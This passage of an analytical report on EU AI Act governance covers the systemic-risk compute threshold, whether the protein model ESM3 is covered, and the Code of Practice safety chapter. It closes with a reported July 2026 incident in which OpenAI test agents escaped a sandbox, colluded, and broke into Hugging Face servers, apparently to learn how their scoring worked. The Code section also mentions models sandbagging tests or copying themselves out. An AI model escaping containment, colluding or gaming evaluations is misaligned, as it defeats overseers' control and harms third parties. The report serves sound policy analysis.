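The Commission can use delegated acts to change the threshold and to add benchmarks and other indicators of capability, without the need for new legislation. Article 51 requires it to act "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, but lets the Commission decide when that is.

Pressure to revise the threshold began before the duties applied. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that the Commission planned to brief governments that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption, though the Act already has a basic one. The Commission preferred to keep the revision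 separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

In February 2026 the review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by MLex and summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the "de-prioritised" items. The Commission was apparently readier to reconsider the threshold than to work out what else should decide whether a model counts as posing systemic risk.

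Two months later it still had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026) pointed out in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that fines would become possible that August under a threshold from 2023, and that developers were about to release tens of models above it.

Nothing public suggests the threshold has changed since. The Scientific Panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June, held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes plans for work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, but does not mention a new threshold, a qualified alert or a designation. The work on evaluations could eventually give the Commission the capability tests it lacks, but in November the panel was still deciding what its first projects should cover.

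### Four options and six models

The Commission could keep the threshold, raise it, add capability tests, or rely on naming models one by one. The table compares these options using six models. Four are real, and their figures come from Epoch. The other two are the student from the distillation example, which I assume performs close to the frontier, and a new frontier model trained with 10^27 operations. The table assumes that the Commission would raise the threshold to 10^26, and that the tests would compare each model with the best ones of late 2026.

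| Model and training compute | Keep 10^25 | Raise to 10^26 | Capability tests | Name one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2: 2.1 × 10^25 | In | Out | Out | Unlikely |
| Claude Opus 4: 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | In | Unclear | Probably out | Unlikely |
| Grok-3: 4.6 × 10^26 | In | In | Probably out | Unlikely |
| Veo 3, a video model: probably above 10^25 | Probably in | Unclear | No standard test | Possible, if widely used |
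| Student model: 8 × 10^24 | Out | Out | In | In, if the Commission notices |
| New frontier model: 10^27 | In | In | In | In, after a decision |

Keeping the threshold at 10^25 would cover Mistral Large 2, a French model from 2024 that is no longer among the most advanced. Its provider would have to meet the extra duties or argue that they should not apply. It would have a fairly good case, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold and has said that "most advanced" does not mean a fixed level of capability. If the Commission accepted such arguments readily, this would be much like raising the threshold, except that the Commission would see the evidence before releasing a model from the duties.

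The present threshold also burdens few companies. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from a dozen developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A developer that already has a process for testing its models and reporting incidents can reuse much of it for the next model. A small developer with one model just above the threshold benefits less from this.

A threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover Mistral Large 2, which helps explain why France favours a higher one. It would still cover Grok-3, which newer models have overtaken. It might or might not cover Claude Opus 4, because Epoch's range for that model includes values above and below 10^26. Anthropic presumably knows the real figure, but an outsider could not easily check it. In November 2026 several civil-society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, raised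 this problem in an open letter. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about compute use and evaluation results.

The main problem with a higher threshold is that it misses efficient models. It does not cover the student model, and it would let developers use ten times as much compute before they have to notify anyone. If developers keep getting more capability from each operation, raising the threshold shortens the list of covered models but increases the chance that a dangerous model is missing from it.

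Of the four options, capability tests come closest to the Act's definition and deal best with the student model. They would also address a complaint by CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that thresholds based on a single quantity depart from technological neutrality, because the tests are the same however a developer built its model.

If tests replaced the threshold, the Commission would lose its early warning, because a developer knows the planned compute before training but can't fully test a model until it has been trained. Test results are also hard to compare for some models. Epoch found no standard benchmarks for the leading image and video models and had to rely on measures such as user preferences. Finally, a provider that wants to stay out of the class has little reason to look hard for its model's best performance.

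The tests would also need a fixed standard of danger, which the current definition lacks. Suppose a model in 2026 can help someone break into a hospital's network. In 2029 a new model with the same ability might be far behind the most advanced models, and its provider could argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities. The hospital would be no safer unless its defences had improved. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act has turned systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. The flexibility helps when models gain new abilities, but here it could let a model with a known dangerous ability fall outside the category because other models have become more dangerous.

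Designating models one by one lets the Commission consider things that neither compute nor a test would show, such as a video model's millions of users, which might make it important. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the Commission's research service, examines this criterion. But the Commission would have to notice each model, gather evidence and justify its decision while the provider was already selling it. On the Commission's reading, for example, the student model's provider need not notify anyone. Designation therefore works better for a few exceptions than for the whole class. It also applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission could not use it for a dangerous model with a narrow purpose.

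It would probably be best to keep compute as the early warning and use capability tests to decide which models stay in the class. The tests should measure models against fixed levels of dangerous ability as well as against the most advanced models. The Commission could still designate models like the student. It could do part of this now, by adding benchmarks through a delegated act and publishing what evidence it accepts from providers who contest the presumption. It would have to resume the work on criteria that it set aside in February 2026. Only raising the threshold would benefit Mistral but still leave out the efficient models that the present threshold misses.

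## ESM3, a biology model at the edge of the rules

ESM3 is an AI model that designs proteins. EvolutionaryScale announced it in June 2024, and the company's team has since joined Biohub, a non-profit biomedical research organisation. ESM3 cannot hold a conversation or write an essay, but some researchers worry that it could help someone develop a biological weapon. If it is not a general-purpose model, its provider has none of the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, however dangerous it is.

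### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) turned the sequence, structure and function of proteins into tokens, much as a language model does with words. They hid some of the tokens and trained the model to fill them in. A user can therefore enter whatever is known, such as part of a shape and a keyword for the function, and ESM3 proposes the rest.

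The developers tested this on green fluorescent protein, a glowing jellyfish protein that laboratories use as a marker. EvolutionaryScale's announcement, *ESM3*, reports that they made 96 of the model's designs in the lab and found one that was unlike any known protein and glowed, though it was 50 times dimmer than natural ones. They had ESM3 continue from that design, and the next 96 included a protein about as bright as the natural ones. It differed from its closest known relative at 96 of 229 positions.

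Hayes and colleagues trained ESM3 in three sizes. The table also includes ESMC 6B, a later protein model from the same team, with the compute figure from its model card, *ESMC 6B*.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 small | 1.4 billion | 6.7 × 10^20 to 2.7 × 10^21 | One version has open weights |
| ESM3 medium | 7.7 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | Through the developer's interface |
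| ESM3 large | 98.5 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Through the developer's interface |
| ESMC 6B | 6 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 | Open weights |

### How strong the evidence of danger is

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for regulating the model. It uses a "biorisk chain" of seven steps that an attacker must complete, from forming the intention to releasing a biological agent. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: designing the agent, learning from test results, building the agent and turning it into a weapon.

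Qureshi and colleagues made this qualitative mapping by reading ESM3's documentation and rating how plausible it was that the model would help with each step, using verbal categories such as "realistic possibility". They ran no experiments and acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

They also argue that help with several steps adds up. If each of the seven steps succeeds half the time, the whole plan succeeds once in 128 attempts. If a model raised four of the steps to 75%, the plan would succeed about once in 25. But these numbers are invented, and an attacker who can't get materials or a laboratory has almost no chance, however good the design is. In the seven-step chain, those practical obstacles are only a single step. Peppin and colleagues (2025), whose work Qureshi and colleagues discuss, think current biological tools are unlikely to raise the real-world risk.

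The available measurements of the open version are fairly reassuring. Before training it, Hayes and colleagues removed 10.6 million sequences resembling those of viruses or of organisms on a US list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also deleted 14% of the function keywords. They compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory results. For viral proteins, the correlation was 0.17, against 0.28 for a similar model without the filtering. For other proteins, it was nearly the same (0.45 against 0.46). On viruses, the filtered model did about as well as a simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another.

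The developers ran these tests themselves, on the smallest model as released, and users can modify its open weights. The tests reveal little about the 98-billion-parameter version, which is better at hard design tasks. Still, the open version is the one with filtered training data, and Qureshi and colleagues chose to analyze it because it is the easiest for an attacker to run.

### The definition in Article 3(63)

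The full definition in Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and fit into many downstream systems.

ESM3 easily meets the condition about downstream systems. For example, the tool *StoPred* uses the open ESM3 model to process protein structures when predicting how many copies of each protein make up a larger complex.

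Generality is harder to judge because the Act does not define it. Under Recital 98, which the European Commission quotes in its questions and answers, models with at least a billion parameters should count as general if their developers trained them on a large amount of data with self-supervision, meaning that the models learned by predicting parts of the data. This suggests that ESM3 is included, since its training fits that description and even its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 99 weakly suggests the opposite, because it gives large generative models as a typical example and mentions text, audio, images and video, but giving a typical example does not rule out other models.

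The wording also leaves unclear how different the tasks must be. ESM3 can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, find a sequence for a given structure, label functions and invent new proteins. A biologist might call these distinct tasks, but a lawyer might call them all protein modelling, and on that reading ESM3 could fail at this first step.

The Act's exemption for AI built solely for scientific research might also apply. EvolutionaryScale calls ESM3 "a tool for scientists", but the company also offered access to industry and was developing specialised versions for drug design, so it would have trouble showing that it built ESM3 solely for scientific research.

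### The Commission's criterion

Because the definition is hard to apply, the European Commission added a simpler test in its July 2025 guidelines. This indicative test treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate either language (as text or speech) or images or video from text.

ESM3 large took about ten times the 10^23 operations set in the Commission's guidelines. The open version falls short of that figure by a factor of at least 37, assuming it took no more compute than the other small versions. Qureshi and colleagues miss this shortfall because they give the large model's compute as that of the smallest. The open version does have the billion parameters mentioned in recital 98, from which the Commission derived its compute figure. But by the formula in the previous section, a model of that size would need about 17 trillion training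 tokens to reach 10^23 operations, and the small ESM3 models were trained on 320 billion at most.

No version of ESM3 meets the language condition on its ordinary meaning. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and says that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. This weighs against treating protein sequences as text, though someone could argue that they qualify because they are strings of letters and the Commission counts computer code as text. ESM3 also accepts and predicts keywords for a protein's function, but these are selected from a fixed vocabulary rather than written freely. Qureshi and colleagues overlook these keywords when they write that ESM3 receives no human-language input.

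The Commission's examples also weigh against applying the rules to ESM3. In one, the Commission would normally exclude a model trained with 10^24 operations to simulate weather or physical systems. ESM3 large used almost exactly that much compute.

The guidelines offer a narrow pathway for including ESM3, though Qureshi and colleagues conclude that there is no clear one. Under paragraph 20, a model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The dispute would then again be about the wording of Article 3(63), with a presumption in the provider's favour. In practice, ESM3 is most likely excluded at this second step, since the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

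### The systemic-risk class

Even if ESM3 counted as general-purpose, the baseline duties would do almost nothing to prevent a biological attack, so the important question is whether the model would also belong to the systemic-risk class.

Even ESM3 large used only about a ninth of the 10^25 operations that trigger the presumption of systemic risk, so the Commission would probably have to designate it for it to count as a systemic-risk model. Qureshi and colleagues have a good textual argument about designation. The criteria in Annex XIII include biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, so the legislators evidently had biology in mind, though they may have been thinking of a chatbot that can also read DNA.

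Qureshi and colleagues also move too quickly in treating help with the steps of the biorisk chain as a high-impact capability. The Act measures such capabilities against the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may be better than a chatbot at designing proteins and useless at everything else, and the definition gives no method for comparing the two. ESM3 could therefore fail at the third step as well.

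### Should the Act cover it?

Qureshi and colleagues argue mainly from the purpose of the rules. Recital 110 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the risk of lowering barriers to weapons development. If legislators were worried about these risks, it makes little sense to cover a model that describes a dangerous protein in English but not one that designs it. They add that a chatbot with its safeguards disabled could explain ESM3's output to a novice, so the two models might be more dangerous together. The rules may also leave out other biological models, such as AlphaFold and RFdiffusion.

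The best argument against inclusion is that a definition wide enough for ESM3 would also cover many harmless scientific models. If generality within one field is enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and waves could be called general-purpose on similar grounds. Its developers, perhaps a university group, would have to write a copyright policy and documentation without making the model any safer. The European Commission wanted to avoid such burdens. When it chose the threshold of 10^23 operations, it set aside several smaller models because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research.

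Restricting access to biological models could also slow medical research. Biohub (2026) reports using ESMFold2, an open model built on ESMC, to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immune research. The search took days, and 36% to 88% of the smallest designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. These are Biohub's own figures, but if other laboratories can get similar results, keeping such tools from them would slow their work.

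Other laws may also address the danger better, since an attacker still has to turn a design into a physical substance. For example, the US health department advises companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen for sequences from listed dangerous agents. This screening works regardless of which model produced the design, although it is less useful against proteins that don't resemble anything on the list.

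The argument about burdens is a convincing reason not to stretch the word "general-purpose", but a much less convincing reason to exempt a specialised model that is dangerous. EvolutionaryScale filtered its data, tested the result and consulted outside experts without any legal duty, and the open model lost almost none of its ordinary usefulness. A legal duty to take these steps would probably not have seriously harmed the company, and without one other developers can skip them.

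### Four remedies

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine. In the quickest, the Commission would read Article 3(63) broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose and designate it as a systemic-risk model. This would require no new guidelines or change in the law. But the Commission would have to give reasons, and a subjective rating of seven steps is weak support for a decision that the provider could contest. Designation would also come late for the open version, because its weights have been public since 2024 and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

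The second remedy needs new guidelines but no change in the law. The Commission could drop the language condition, add an exception to it, or test for generality within a specialised field. Without the condition, the criterion would cover ESM3 large and ESMC 6B but not the open ESM3, which was trained with too little compute. The chess and weather models the Commission gives as examples would also meet the criterion, and their providers would have to rely on the exception for narrow models. A test for generality within a field would be more precise, but the Commission would have to develop it first. It has started collecting relevant research, including six outside studies on how to identify and classify general-purpose models, published by its Joint Research Centre (2025).

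The EU could also act by changing other laws, even if it left the AI Act as it is. Its export controls already cover some biotechnology but not the weights of biological models. Adding the weights would help limit the spread of such models across borders, but would not help against an attacker inside the EU. The proposed European Biotech Act could require risk assessments for biological tools, though in May 2026 Qureshi and colleagues described this and similar initiatives as still at an early stage.

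The most thorough remedy is to amend the AI Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues suggest changing Article 51, but the Act also defines systemic risk by reference to general-purpose models, so legislators would have to rewrite that definition too. This remedy would take the longest, but it would cover a specialised model that could help cause a serious attack without covering the weather model. Legislators would need to specify what counts as dangerous and what evidence the Commission must have. On the evidence published so far, the open version of ESM3 would probably not count as dangerous under a reasonable standard, and the large version has had too little public testing to tell.

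## The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

Article 55 sets four duties for providers of systemic-risk models but omits most of the detail a company would need to carry them out. The Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 supplies that detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it over a year, in a process with more than 1,400 participants, according to the European Commission.

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies to providers of systemic-risk models. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts their number at only 5 to 15 companies.

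Suppose one of these companies has signed the Code and is training a language model called Heron, which can write software, search the web and operate a computer. On 1 June the company notifies the Commission that the training run will pass the compute threshold. It plans to release Heron on 1 October.

### The framework

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how it manages systemic risk across its models. If it does not have one, its management must approve one by 29 June, four weeks after the notification, and at least two weeks before the release. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

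In the framework, the company explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it would need as its models become more dangerous. It must also forecast when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached. For example, it might estimate that within nine months one of its models will be able to carry out a complete cyberattack without help.

The company also chooses "trigger points", the moments when it will run quick tests on a model, such as each doubling of the training compute or each new tool the model can use. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a guide for industry, wrongly describes them as a set of legal compute thresholds that bring additional duties. The company sets the trigger points itself and need not base them on compute.

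Finally, the framework must show who is responsible for what. In a large company, the executive who monitors systemic risk should not also run research or product development, because they would then have to judge their own projects. The company reviews the framework every 12 months, or sooner if something casts doubt on it, such as a serious incident with a similar model.

### The four risks every signatory must assess

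The company must assess four "specified" risks, even if it thinks that Heron is unlikely to cause any of them:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model could enable an attack or accident, for example by making it much easier for a novice to produce a weapon.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
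- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include harm to public mental health, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. The company has more freedom here because it initially decides whether Heron could cause such a harm and whether the harm would be systemic.

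The Commission may take the second group more seriously than a company might like. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks.

For each risk it has identified, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One scenario for Heron might be that a small criminal group uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software and lock the hospital's files.

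### Testing Heron

The company now has to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. It gathers existing information from sources such as research papers and incident databases, and then tests the model. The chapter lets the company choose its methods, which might include question sets, adversarial testing or a "human uplift study", in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

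Testers have to try to bring out everything Heron can do. If criminals could remove its safety training by fine-tuning it, the testers should be at least as able to do so. They must also reduce the risk that Heron deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. The chapter treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, so the testers would need a near-final version by about 3 September.

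Besides running its own tests, the company must appoint outside evaluators who have relevant expertise and do not depend on it financially or otherwise. There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model. Its relevant benchmark scores must be no higher, and the company must know of no other reason to expect more risk. Heron would not qualify because it is more capable than its predecessors. The second is for a company that searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. It can go ahead without one but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

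A weakness of the first exception is that the earlier model may never have gone through the full assessment. If that model was already on the market when the chapter came out, the company only has to know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each of the four specified risks, the company must define "risk tiers", which are levels of dangerous capability. They have to be measurable, and at least one must be higher than anything the model has reached. For cyber offence, the company might write:

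1. Heron can find known flaws in small programs.
2. Heron can carry out a complete attack on a poorly defended network.
3. Heron can carry out a complete attack on a well-defended network, such as a power company's.

Suppose the company decides that a model reaches tier 3 if it succeeds in half of the attempts, and won't release a model that does. Heron succeeds in 3 attempts out of 20, or 15%. The chapter requires a safety margin, because the testers may have missed part of Heron's ability, or users may find ways around the safeguards. But the company judges how large the margin should be, and it might well conclude that 15% is far enough below 50%. A more cautious company could set the limit at 10% and keep the same model off the market. Both companies could be following the Code if they gave good reasons.

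If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has added safeguards, restricted access or taken other measures, and then repeated the assessment. As worded, the chapter applies this rule to developing and using a model as well as selling it, although how far the Act itself binds a company before release is disputed.

Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider going further because a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system. The chapter does not provide for these clauses. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Each company could still argue that its circumstances are exceptional.

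### Safeguards

The company could remove dangerous material from Heron's training data, train Heron to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, or at first limit access to its hacking abilities to security firms that the company has vetted. The safeguards it chooses must hold up reasonably well against people who try to get around them.

The company must also protect the model's parameters from theft, and the chapter is much more specific about this requirement. The company must plan for attackers comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It must also plan for insiders, including AI models, since a model might copy itself out of the company's systems. An appendix lists measures such as encryption and background checks, but the company may replace them with others that achieve the same purpose. A model is exempt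 from this requirement if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

### The report to the AI Office

Before the release, the company writes a Model Report. The report must explain in detail why Heron's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. It includes the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators.

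The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and the company only has to provide it by the day it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late. In that case it must send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead, but the AI Office might not receive the detailed test results until Heron has been on sale for three weeks.

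The company must update the report if the reasoning in it no longer holds. This requirement also covers gains in capability that the compute threshold does not capture. For example, if the company makes Heron materially more capable by letting it reason for longer, it must complete a new assessment before it offers the change to customers. It must also update the report at least every six months while Heron is among its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

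Outside researchers can keep looking for problems after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to Heron, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against those who follow the rules and publish what they find, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

### Reporting incidents

The company must look for serious incidents itself, for instance in police and media reports, and send the AI Office an initial report within a fixed time:

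| What Heron directly or indirectly led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident, or considers it reasonably likely. Suppose criminals use Heron to break into a hospital's network, and the company learns of the model's role on 10 November. It must report by 15 November, or by 12 November if the attack has irreversibly disrupted the hospital's work. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

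Samwald and colleagues added that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without that statement, a company's lawyers might advise it to wait to report until it was certain its model had played a part.

### Which decisions the AI Office can contest

The company makes nearly all the decisions about Heron first. The AI Office can then contest them because the company must meet standards such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" and remains bound by Article 55.

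| The company decides | The AI Office can contest |
|---|---|
| Which risks to assess beyond the four | Whether it overlooked one |
| How and when to test | Whether the methods were good enough |
| Which outside evaluators to appoint | Whether they were independent and qualified, or whether an exception applied |
| Where to set the risk tiers | Whether the tiers are measurable and the reasons convincing |
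| Whether to release the model | Whether the risks were in fact acceptable |
| Whether Heron contributed to an incident | Whether it reported in time and in full |

The AI Office can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But the chapter contains no standard risk tiers to compare with the company's own, so the Office would have to show that the company's reasoning was poor or that a test was inadequate. That is harder than showing that a model exceeded a limit.

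### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for a provider to show that it complies with the Act, but the Code's objectives say that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing would not protect Heron's provider if it carried out every measure and the AI Office still found that it had not properly reduced a systemic risk.

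The European Commission expects companies that don't sign the Code to explain their own measures, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. With signatories, it focuses on whether they follow the Code. Companies that reject the Code may therefore still have to explain why their own measures are as good.

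Signing was most beneficial in the first year, when the AI Office promised not to reproach signatories for not yet putting everything into practice. That period ended on 2 August 2026. A signatory can withdraw at any time. Soon after the Code appeared, members of a European Parliament working group stressed that its effect would depend on how well the AI Office monitored it, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

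### Who has signed and who has refused

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Many of the other full signatories are smaller firms, such as Almawave and Pleias, which probably have no systemic-risk model, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how many frontier developers follow the chapter.

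Meta is not on the list of signatories. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also names the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as not having signed.

The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signing also adds less work for large developers than the chapter's length suggests, because many of them already had safety frameworks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in the third draft with what leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar comparison for its own practices shortly before enforcement began.

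Meta gave its reasons in July 2025, when its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI objected mainly to the copyright rules, which it called over-reach. The Commission replies that the Code creates no new obligations and only helps companies meet existing ones.

The Commission is formally right, because Meta can ignore the Code and comply in another way, but Kaplan had a point about the level of detail. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention outside evaluators or free access for researchers. If the Commission uses the Code to judge what other companies do, those measures become hard to avoid. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected the chapter to work as a minimum standard that might influence practice worldwide, which is what the chapter's supporters hope for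 and roughly what Meta complained about.

### Whether the Code keeps pace with new models

Supporters of a code argue that it can adapt to new technology faster than a statute can. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments, according to Arab48's news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

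The text of the Code has not kept pace in this way, as there is no sign of any revision since July 2025. The AI Office must review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had an appendix on review and updating, but the final text lacks one. Any new version also needs the signatories' agreement, which may be the greater obstacle, since a company that thinks a revision is too strict can refuse to sign.

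The AI Office has meanwhile explained parts of the existing text. It gave its view on marginal-risk clauses in the taskforce of signatories, which it chairs. In October 2026 the Commission also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how companies should divide responsibility for risk among their staff. The report includes a detailed checklist and sets priorities for companies. This guidance is useful, but it interprets the 2025 Code and does not change it.

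The better case for the Code is that much of it can adapt without revision. "State of the art" means the forefront of research and practice, so a hacking test that was good enough in 2025 may not be good enough for Heron. The Code also requires a tier that the model has not reached, so once a model passes the company's highest tier, the company must define a higher one. The drafters also looked well ahead when they listed possible sources of risk, which include models that automate AI research, copy themselves or collude with other models.

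This flexibility leaves most of the updating to the companies, but only a revision of the Code can change the list of four specified risks. If a new danger as serious as those four appeared, a company could still decide that its model did not pose it. The AI Office could disagree only if it noticed the decision.

### Acceptable risk without a number

The Code requires companies to keep risks acceptable but lets them define "acceptable". *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) criticises AI regulation in general on this point, arguing that no major framework specifies acceptable risk in measurable terms. It compares this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. The paper does not discuss the Code in this argument, but it applies to the Code as well. Heron's tiers are measurable, but the company chose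 what to measure and where to set the thresholds.

Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions under which it applies. A statistical test would then show whether a system stays below the limit. The test makes many small random changes to an input and uses the system's confidence scores to estimate how often the system would give a wrong answer. On small networks of about 300 neurons, designed to avoid aircraft collisions, the estimates were within 1% of the exact values.

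The usual reply is that fixed numbers would be premature. Samwald and colleagues called the search for the best safety methods "an evolving challenge". Similarly, when the Commission approved the Code, it noted that the Code had no formal performance indicators but considered the reporting commitments adequate for now, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

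The limits of the proposed test support this reply. It measures random errors, not deliberate attacks, and a person who wants help with a nerve agent will choose his words carefully and try again when the model refuses. There may also be no single wrong answer to count, because several harmless answers can add up to a dangerous plan. Levy and Perl themselves cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases after trivial changes in wording. A regulator who set a maximum rate of harmful answers would therefore also have to specify the wording of the test questions, and companies could then train their models for those questions.

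So it is probably too early for a number like the one in aviation, but that is not a reason for each company to set its own tiers. The drafters described the attackers that a company must keep away from its model's parameters, down to the size of the team and the budget. The AI Office could describe dangerous capabilities in the same way. For biology, it could test whether people without laboratory training can complete a specified harmless procedure, similar to a step in making a weapon, after a month with the model. The pass mark would still be a matter of judgement, but a public authority would set the same one for every company. The review due in 2027 would be a good time to add such tests.

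## The Hugging Face break-in, Claude Mythos and models not on general sale

The company in the Heron example always planned to sell its model, so it is clearly a provider under the Act. Other powerful models matter before they go on sale, or never go on sale. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the model that set off that spring's debate about AI and hacking, to selected organisations only. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models and data sets for other developers. Both cases are awkward for the Act because its duties depend on a company placing a model on the market.

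### What happened in July 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that some of its models had got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and they were looking for material that would help them pass. They were running as agents, programs that can carry out a long series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. OpenAI had also switched off some of their usual safeguards so that the results would reflect their full abilities.

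The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data without any human directing them to, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

OpenAI then let three outside investigators spend six days at the company. Two were from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had received tasks that turned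 out to be impossible. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers.

These figures are approximate, because the investigators had more material than they could read and left much of the analysis to AI tools they call "often-unreliable". They also did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident. But they worked from a large set of the agents' messages and transcripts, and nobody seems to dispute the outline of what happened.

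### Which models took part

Two models were involved, and the Act may treat them quite differently.

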